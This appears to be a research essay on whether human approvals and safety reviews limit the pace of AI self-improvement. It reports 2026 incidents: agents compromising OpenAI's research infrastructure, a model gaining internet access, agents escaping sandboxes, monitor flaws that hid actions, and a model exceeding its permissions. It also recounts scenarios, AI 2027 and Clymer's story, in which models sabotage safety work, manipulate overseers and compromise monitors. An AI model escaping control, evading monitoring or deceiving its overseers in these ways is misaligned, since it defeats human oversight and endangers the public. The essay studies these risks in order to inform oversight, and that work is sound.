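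A company can also shorten a review without dropping it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. More recently, according to OpenAI's published account, the company announced on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might be at the Critical level. It concluded 25 days later, on 1 September, that Astra was at that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Staff and experts tested the model on public and private benchmarks and used it against a hardened browser and operating system. They also built a new set of 20 recent software flaws, because Astra might have seen the older public problems in training. The 25 days include the time OpenAI spent strengthening the safeguards, so they don't show how long people took to judge the results.

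Anthropic's rules require an outside review only if a model passes the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has withheld so much that readers of the public report can't judge its conclusions. A model passes the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also passes if AI progress has become twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks comes close to the second condition but measures something narrower. When a review isn't compulsory, the Trust can still ask for one. It had not asked for a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

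### OpenAI's stoppage in the summer of 2026

The best evidence on what happens when safety rules stop work comes from OpenAI. On 20 July, it shut down the service that ran code during training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The shutdown was temporary, but research resumed only in stages and under tighter restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
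|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the code-running service, then restored it with tighter restrictions |
| After the shutdown | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Required all work on Astra to move to higher-security environments |
| 18 August | Still held its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
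| 1 September | Still held some smaller experimental runs |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restarted work. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. When Astra's stricter rules arrived, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments before other work.

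A process like this can make the last project in the queue wait much longer than the first, even if each decision is quick. If a company had 200 workloads and its security team could clear ten a day, half would wait more than two working weeks and the last would wait four. OpenAI hasn't said how many workloads it had or how long each took to clear, but it says the changes took "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delays. This suggests that a large part of the wait was for rebuilding rather than deliberation, and agents could speed up the rebuilding.

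Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the stoppage, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability.

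### What the computing figures can and can't show

After the 20 July shutdown, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. In the week after the 7 August restriction, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a rise in work on other models offset about 85% of that fall.

The likely reason is that the July shutdown stopped many teams from running code, while the August rules applied to one family of models. Researchers who couldn't work on Astra could use the chips for a different model, but researchers who couldn't run code had fewer alternatives. A company that wanted a safety gate to slow its research would have to restrict a shared facility or cap total computing power. If it wanted the gate to disrupt research as little as possible, it would restrict one model at a time.

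Research may have slowed even though chip use stayed steady, because researchers presumably preferred the work they had been doing before. Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in these figures. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose each chip contributed a fixed amount to research, and that amount was lower for chips working on other models.

| Value of a chip on other models, compared with one on Astra | Fall in the value of that week's work |
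|---|---|
| The same | 2% |
| Half | 14% |
| One-fifth | 31% |

OpenAI hasn't published anything that would settle which row is right. Its figures cover only one week of the reinforcement learning work it analysed, and there is no otherwise identical company without the restrictions to compare it with. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and that staff reported finding other uses for the chips.

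The 59.2% fall is also measured from an unusual starting point. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the end of that testing rather than to the restriction blocking ordinary research. But the July shutdown had already reduced research, so a comparison with early August leaves out whatever OpenAI had lost by then.

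The weekly figures also don't measure the delay to a particular project. OpenAI's largest planned run was meant for future versions of Astra. Chips used for smaller models in August produced some results, but probably did not advance that run. If the next Astra would have helped with research on the model after it, that help is delayed too, as in Burtsev's model of self-improvement.

Safety rules also slow work without stopping it. OpenAI estimated that its new automated monitoring, which checks models' reasoning and actions as they work, uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, an affected workload would get about a sixth less done, which over twelve weeks equals the work lost in a two-week stop. The estimate varies a lot between workloads and covers only the computing used to run models, so the loss across the whole company is smaller.

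Anthropic stopped some training that summer too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its researchers could presumably train in the other environments, much as OpenAI's researchers turned to other models. But if the riskier environments teach skills that the others don't, the model would still have learned them later.

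### A second pause, and a model held back

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

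During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and errors in OpenAI's own services that let them break out of their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and tightened its restrictions. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

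Agents could search at any hour for flaws that people would otherwise have had to look for by hand. This may help explain why the second pause lasted 11 days, although that pause was also a response to a smaller incident and followed a summer of security work. More testing can inform the decision about when defences are good enough, but people still had to make it.

No outside body had to confirm that judgement. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. When The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the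 two organisations had not verified the fixes and training had been under way for three weeks.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 23 days before the second pause. If that pause also covered this run, the run was active for at most 23 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. OpenAI hasn't said when it originally planned to start the run, so the delay could be shorter than the remaining 50 days.

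One model's release has taken even longer. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. In its November account, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases. Holding a model back from the public need not slow research if staff can keep using it. But under the November rules, internal use has its own safety review, and a model that exceeds its permissions is also a problem for a company whose staff give it access to code and internal systems.

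OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it made new kinds of error in limited use by staff, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier tests had missed these, so OpenAI turned the errors into new tests. A review before internal use would probably have approved the model, because the tests that would have stopped it didn't exist yet.

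### A gate inside the training run

Most safety rules apply when a model is finished, but much of the summer's trouble occurred during training and testing. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a complete argument backed by evidence that the risks are acceptable, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

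The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or release. OpenAI suggests that both agents and people check the training data, with people reviewing its quality manually. It also suggests that developers measure how often a model notices it is being tested and set a level at which training must stop. Developers should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later, and let automated monitors stop a run while alerting a person.

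Reading training data by hand, like reading code, is limited by how fast people can read. The written case may take less time, since agents can collect the evidence and draft much of the argument. But somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and METR's review of Anthropic's survey shows that a short, tidy argument can leave the main question unanswered.

Such a gate slows a short training run proportionally more than a long one. Suppose a 60-day run stops at two checkpoints, each time for five days while people review the safety evidence. The run takes 70 days, about a sixth longer. If better methods and hardware cut the training to six days, the same reviews would stretch the run to 16 days and take up nearly two-thirds of that time. The chips could do other work during the ten days of review, as they did in August, but the run itself would not advance.

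The alternative is to let the run continue during the review and stop it if necessary. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control system can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of the order. If the alarm is real, a model could carry on for up to an hour before anyone stops it. This approach delays research far less than a five-day review, but people then have to deal with whatever the model did in that hour.

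## How do takeoff scenarios treat human approval?

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 ended when people decided that training could resume. Human approval plays a small part in most forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. But a forecast that research will run 50 or 2,000 times faster also depends on how quickly people approve the work and whether their approval is still required.

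The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research, and it has two endings. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present it as a prediction, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, though their median dates were somewhat later.

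### What people do at OpenBrain

The speed-ups in AI 2027 measure algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, and exclude gains from adding chips. With a speed-up of 10, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up | What people at OpenBrain do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Manage agents closely, giving them small chunks of work |
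| January 2027 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of agents |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agents do all the coding; people manage them and help choose what to study |
| June 2027 | 10 | The best researchers still add ideas and plans, but most staff can't usefully contribute |
| September 2027 | 50 | People can barely follow the work |

In the scenario, AI doubles the pace by the end of 2026. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic that autumn, although METR's figure doesn't isolate algorithms.

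AI 2027 describes a June 2027 in which the best human researchers wake up each day to another week's worth of progress and work in shifts around the clock to keep up. When they suggest an idea, the AI agents often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work. Some of the other staff harm the research by micromanaging their agents, and others watch the performance numbers climb.

AI 2027 estimates that removing the people at this point would halve the speed-up in research, from 10 to 5. This estimate reflects the value of people's ideas and feedback, but it doesn't show how long the agents wait for that feedback or how much faster they would go without waiting. If all the research had to wait 65 hours over a weekend for feedback, it would lose 27 days of progress at the pace before the speed-up. In September, when the speed-up is 50, the loss would be more than four months.

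### Approvals that never reach the research

OpenBrain avoids many approvals by keeping its best models to itself. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, its newest model, partly because tests suggest the model could survive and copy itself if it escaped. It continues to use Agent-2 for research. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the scenario that companies often take a few months to release a model after getting their first internal results, and spend part of that time searching for dangerous behaviour. A company that doesn't plan a release can skip that delay.

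Britain's AI Security Institute loses its say in a similar way. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment but defined deployment as external deployment only, so the institute never sees the models that do the research. When OpenBrain releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, in July, outside testers get it one week before release. In reality, METR took 52 days to finish reviewing part of one Anthropic report.

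AI 2027 explains why no public authority steps in early. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe Congress and the courts as too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. The White House could stop the company, but its advisers fear losing to China.

Inside OpenBrain, people stop checking most of the work because there is too much of it. Agent-3 does in a day what takes people several days to double-check. If that describes a single copy and "several" means three, people would need 600,000 working days to check one day's output from its 200,000 copies, while about 200 OpenBrain researchers had access to the secret project in January. The company therefore has Agent-2 supervise Agent-3. It later has Agent-3 read every line of code that Agent-4 writes and report anything suspicious to people, so human review depends on the weaker model noticing a problem.

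By November 2026, OpenAI's real rules had become stricter than OpenBrain's in one respect, because they included a safety review before internal use. The scenario is more accurate about monitoring, since automated monitors at Anthropic, like those at OpenBrain, read nearly everything and pass a tiny share to people.

### The committee vote

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tools detect it thinking about deception during unrelated tasks. The team wants to stop using the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

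An employee leaks the team's memo, and in October the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes on whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally, and the result determines the scenario's ending.

In AI 2027's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 understands office politics better than anyone in the company. It prevents alarming evidence from appearing and gives the committee evidence that encourages trust in it. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

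In the other AI 2027 ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing sides would lead to the opposite ending. OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them contradicting one another, and gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but speeds up research only by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

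People remain involved because the team doesn't fully trust its AI systems. They read and argue about experiment reports and safety cases, while agents do most of the intellectual work. Every committee member must also approve changes to the document that sets out how the models should behave. But by April 2028 the human safety researchers can't keep up with Safer-4. AI systems have written most of the safety case and the tests, and some staff beg for more time. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

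In both endings of "AI 2027", people lose the ability to judge the AIs' work, but this happens about seven months later in the slowdown ending. People there use the extra months to check an earlier model that can then help oversee its successors. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown.

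Four months is a short delay for such a large change of plan. It depends on the president forcing rival American companies to give up most of their chips, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A company that slowed down without such help could fall much further behind.

The story explains why people give up their power to approve, which makes it more useful than a forecast that leaves out human approval from the start. The reasons include competition, inconclusive evidence, the models' record of good results and deliberate manipulation. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give an everyday example, in which users at first insist on approving an assistant's purchases, then gradually let it make small ones as it earns their trust. Any prediction that a real committee would vote to continue is a guess about a few people. OpenAI's decision to stop some of its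 most advanced work in 2026, with rivals close behind, is some evidence that companies don't always choose speed.

### How the takeoff forecast counts human time

The dates in the AI 2027 story come from a separate calculation, its *Takeoff Forecast*. The forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best human coder on AI research faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. It then estimates how long people would take to reach each later milestone without AI help or more computing power for training, and divides by the speed-up from AI. Steve Newman summarised the median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

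| Milestone | Speed-up once reached | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher, better than the best person at all the intellectual work of AI research | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person at AI research | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | |

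If the speed-up grows at a steady percentage rate between milestones, the three gaps take about 4.1, 3.6 and 1.9 months. In total, 117 years of human research would take about nine and a half months, close to the nine months in the story. The sum is rough, since adding medians doesn't give the median of the total. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also think the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen five times slower or faster.

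AI 2027 defines the speed-up as the rate of progress with AI compared with the rate without it. In principle this covers everything that takes time, and the definition explicitly includes running experiments. But the scenario explains why a huge AI workforce speeds up research only 4 or 50 times by citing diminishing returns to coding and a shortage of computing power for experiments. It doesn't mention time spent waiting for a person to decide. The speed-ups for superhuman systems are educated guesses, since nobody has observed such a system.

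A simple change to the calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose human approvals took up a share h of the time in the human-only forecast and never got faster, while everything else sped up as predicted. The takeoff would then last

(1 − h) × 9.5 months + h × 117 years

| Share of the old schedule taken by approvals | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months |
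| 0.1% | 11 months |
| 1% | 2 years |
| 5% | 6.6 years |

Even a 1% share would more than double the length of the takeoff. This estimate applies Amdahl's law to a forecast with enormous speed-ups, and it assumes that people approve work as often per unit of progress as they did before. Approvals tied to the number of experiments could stretch a takeoff over years. A company could instead ask for one decision per generation of models. If all work stopped for a 52-day review at each of the three later milestones, the takeoff would last about five months longer, or 15 months in total.

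The companion forecast, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, assumes that neither governments nor companies slow development. This assumption is reasonable for estimating what the technology permits, but it makes the resulting date a poor guide if a company does stop.

### Later versions of the forecast

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expects smaller speed-ups before that point. People still take part in most of the research during this period, so smaller speed-ups keep them involved for longer.

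METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a second phase in the AI Futures model, in which AI with superhuman research taste speeds up progress beyond what automated coding achieves. METR's own model doesn't treat taste separately, so it predicts when automation arrives but not how fast progress is afterwards. Better taste shortens the search for good ideas, but it doesn't determine who has to approve a training run.

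*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, makes competition tighter by putting two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. It also departs from the ending in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. A company with a one-month lead would lose it by stopping for a 52-day review. If companies require human approval for risky steps only when they can accept the delay, the shorter lead makes them less likely to keep requiring it.

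### Newman's argument and the replies

Newman accepts that AI 2027 is unusually thorough, but argues that its forecast depends on nearly every part of AI research speeding up. Besides designing and analysing experiments, a company has to collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. He notes that Amdahl's law often limits gains even when engineers want only a twofold speedup, whereas the takeoff forecast reaches a 2,000-fold speedup.

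Newman uses an invented company to explain the problem. Its research involves 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the workload. Suppose AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up by at most a factor of 100.

The takeoff forecast already addresses a version of this objection. It argues that an AI that was poor at running experiments but excellent at choosing them could still more than double the rate of progress, because it would learn more from each experiment. Newman replies that this holds when progress is the product of two factors, but that real research involves many activities, and strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another.

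Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered a different answer in a comment on the essay. The takeoff forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the best human researcher's job, including whatever that researcher finds hardest to automate. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a thread under the essay, accordingly interprets each milestone in the forecast as referring to the AI's weakest necessary skill. If AI still can't do ten necessary activities well enough, it hasn't reached the milestone.

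Greenblatt added that the AI would run about 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as good as people at Newman's last ten activities and extra copies didn't help, those activities would take a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit on the speedup from 100 times to 3,000 times. He compared this to making a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and running them at a thousand times human speed. He would expect mathematics to progress more than a thousand times faster, however varied the work.

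Newman accepted much of this, but he still doubted that AI could go from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher as quickly as the forecast predicts. He also questioned whether "AI researcher" is too narrow a name for a system that must do nearly everything involved in building better models. Greenblatt thought the speed-ups in AI 2027 were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and he expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall. He also thought that a lack of computing power for experiments could be a serious limit.

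The reply answers Newman's original point, but partly by moving the difficulty to an earlier stage. If a milestone requires competence at every necessary task, the hard tasks no longer limit the speed-up after it, but they can delay reaching it. A forecaster who doubts that AI will soon learn to plan research can accept all of Greenblatt's arithmetic and still expect a long wait between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher.

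### Skill and permission

Approvals are a harder case for Greenblatt's reply. Suppose each copied mathematician had to send every theorem to one human editor before anyone could build on it. Making the mathematicians faster or smarter would only lengthen the editor's queue. An AI could find mistakes better than the editor and still lack the authority to publish.

Greenblatt's reply covers the human steps that exist only because AI can't yet do them well, not approvals that people keep because they don't trust the AI or because a law requires them. Trust may even become harder to establish as AI gets more skilled. In AI 2027, people need days to check one day of Agent-3's work, and by the following spring they can't check Safer-4's work at all.

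The definition of the speed-up leaves out many of these approvals. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, replied to Newman that the speed-up should include everything researchers and engineers now do at AI companies to make models better at AI research. That excludes decisions by chief executives or regulators about releasing a model. Another commenter divided model development into six parts and suggested that safety evaluation could be set aside when estimating how fast a company could improve its models internally. That may be a fair simplification if evaluation runs alongside the research, but after a serious incident evaluation can hold up the research, as it did at OpenAI.

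In AI 2027, human judgement limits progress in one field while agents advance quickly in another. In the race ending, OpenBrain has perhaps ten AI safety specialists and a huge number of Agent-3 copies. The copies can run experiments quickly, but the specialists can't trust them to tell a real solution from one that only looks good, so the research waits for human judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland also note that an AI that escaped its data centre could move faster because it would no longer need human approval. Their scenario thus treats human approval as a constraint on a highly capable AI, though the forecast includes no time for it.

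Human approvals, unlike gaps in a model's research skill, can be removed by a decision, which favours a fast takeoff. A committee can drop its approvals in an afternoon, and the delay they caused then disappears at once. Trends in AI ability therefore can't show when approvals will end, and a forecaster has to predict how people will behave when dropping them would save months. AI 2027's story is an attempt at this, but the speed-ups in its takeoff forecast depend on approvals being dropped, and the forecast doesn't estimate how likely that is.

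### Other scenarios

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also noted that once 70% of a job is automated, the remaining 30% soon limits the speed of the work. His best guess was that the last, hardest skills to automate would delay a rapid acceleration by a couple of years.

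Aschenbrenner's argument about the last 30%, like Greenblatt's, concerns what AI can do. He expected the American government to become deeply involved in decisions, and thought a comfortable lead over China would let it spend some time on safety. In his account, people could still delay the work, but the authority to do so would move from a company towards the state, and the length of any delay would depend on the lead.

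Josh Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) describes a fictional company, OpenEye, and its model U3. As U3 takes over research, its reasoning becomes unreadable to staff, and it later compromises the systems meant to monitor it. Human approvals stay in place, but they lose their value because the people giving them no longer know what they are approving. The race ending of *AI 2027* has much the same result, though its oversight committee also openly hands some decisions to the AI.

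Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates progress after a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It holds computing power constant and calculates how quickly software alone could improve. The simulation starts after someone has approved the deployment, when the human researchers are no longer needed. It can estimate how fast software might improve without people, but it gives no reason to think a company would remove every approval.

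Anthropic's June 2026 report describes three possible futures. In one, which Anthropic considers unlikely, progress stalls and the world spends years adopting roughly today's AI. In another, which it considers more likely, AI does most of the development work while people continue to choose directions and judge results. Human review can then limit the pace of development.

Under full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, with people mostly moving to oversight, validation and verification. It doesn't explain why this work wouldn't hold the AI up. If the next model has to wait until people have verified the last one, verification would also limit the pace. Anthropic's argument rests on AI's abilities continuing to improve. To conclude that computing power would be the only limit, it would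 also need to argue that human approval wouldn't slow the work.

Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to the world outside the laboratory. Faster research can't shorten the decades it takes to observe a drug's long-term effects, for example, or bring an election forward. Its report treats these as limits on how quickly most people would feel the effects of AI, not on how quickly AI could improve itself.

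In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to keep control, since a system nobody can control makes too many expensive errors.

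That argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and other users of AI. An AI company improving its own models has fewer outsiders to convince. The institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe could therefore slow the spread of AI without slowing its development much, unless governments made approval a condition of training or internal use.

The table distinguishes scenarios that give people a reason to drop an approval from those that leave it out. "Skill" means the scenario argues that AI will be able to do the work, which may not show that people will allow it to.

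| Scenario | Approval step | When it shrinks or ends | Stated justification | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, before the vote | People checking agents' research | April to September 2027 | Too much work to read; weaker models monitor it instead | Argued |
| AI 2027, before the vote | Outside review of the best models | When OpenBrain keeps them for internal use | Agreement covers external deployment only | Argued |
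| AI 2027, race ending | Committee permission | Formally kept; almost automatic by mid-2028 | Rivalry with China, apparent success, manipulation by Agent-5 | Argued |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Safety team's judgement of new models | April 2028, when people can't keep up | DeepCent close behind; safety case seems sound | Argued |
| AI 2027's takeoff forecast | Any approval that adds a wait | No separate delay counted after the superhuman coder | AI matches the weakest necessary human skill | Skill argued; permission assumed |
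| *Situational Awareness* | Human part in research decisions | When AI masters the last skills, perhaps a couple of years after the first automated researchers | AI can do the whole job; the state gains authority | Skill argued; permission partly discussed |
| Clymer's story | Company oversight of U3 | When U3 compromises the monitoring | Deception, with no decision to end oversight | Argued |
| Forethought's simulation | All researchers' decisions | Before the simulation starts | Starting condition | Assumed |
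| Anthropic, substantial automation | Choosing directions, judging results | Kept | People still do these better; review can limit the pace | No removal |
| Anthropic, full self-improvement | Any approval that delays the next model | When AI can build its own successor | Continuing trends in ability | Skill argued; permission assumed |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Human control in organisations | Kept for decades | Slow institutions and the cost of errors | No removal |

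## Will developers keep the human steps, and should they?

Companies can drop a human approval whenever they choose, and competition gives them a reason to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train models without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

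Anthropic gave a fuller version of this argument in June. One company could pause immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

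This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company. But every leading company can make it, so all of them might carry on even if all would prefer to stop. The argument is weaker against short stops to deal with a specific problem, since an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September is unlikely to change who leads. Anthropic also gives up nothing by making its offer until someone builds a way to verify a joint pause. Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, and that critics accuse it of using safety as a competitive tactic.

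Cost adds to the pressure to cut human steps. According to Anthropic, writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, so checking makes up a growing share of the remaining human time. An hour of a skilled reviewer's time costs as much as several hours of work by agents like those in Anthropic's safety experiment.

Reviewers are also losing track of what they approve. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one wrote. They also cite Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster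 on average.

These pressures reinforce one another. A reviewer who can't follow the work catches fewer mistakes but still takes time to respond. The company then has evidence that the review achieves little, so dropping it looks sensible.

### Proposals to keep people involved

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a consensus statement in Beijing. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". A company could provide approval with a signature, but assistance requires people to do some of the work. If AI reached level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, where humans have little or no involvement, a company would not meet that standard even if an executive signed off every new model. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so it is less clear when a model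 starts to improve itself.

A government could instead require companies to wait. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Eli Lifland and three colleagues suggest that companies should wait some minimum time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public would then usually get a model before the company used it to develop successors. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

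The delay matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. If it doubles every seven months, as it used to, the figure is about two-fifths. Lifland and his colleagues therefore hope that people who doubt a rapid takeoff will accept the rule, since it would have little downside if they are right.

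In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, which assumes a half-year delay, an improvement's effect doubles in about ten months. Adding nine months to the delay would raise the doubling time to at least two years. His numbers are illustrative, but they show why a fixed wait could greatly slow self-improvement even if no person judges a model's work.

The rule has drawbacks. Auditors inside each company would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. It would also delay a safe model as long as a dangerous one. The AI Futures Project would prefer limits based on each company's measured risk if outside assessors could measure that risk well. Lifland and his colleagues spent less than a week on their ideas and examined this rule less closely than some others.

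They also take the objection about China seriously. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. That limits what the United States could gain by acting alone. But a rule for all American companies would remove a cautious company's fear of being overtaken by a domestic rival.

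Some pressure comes from inside the companies. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory.

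Embedded evaluators could more easily start a review before a model is ready, but access alone doesn't give them the power to stop work. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that neither company has promised to let the evaluators test whether staff understand what they build.

State laws are pushing companies to adopt more formal checks. Bodkin and colleagues cite the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check that management processes exist, not what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires leading AI companies to show evidence of understanding before doing further work.

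Federal support is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most capable models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, rather than any single company.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose to fill this gap with comprehension audits, in which people explain their work to an outside examiner without help from AI. The audit works like an oral examination:

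1. Auditors learn the company's systems and methods, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases.
2. They pick a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe. It may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much AI did.
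3. They study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board.

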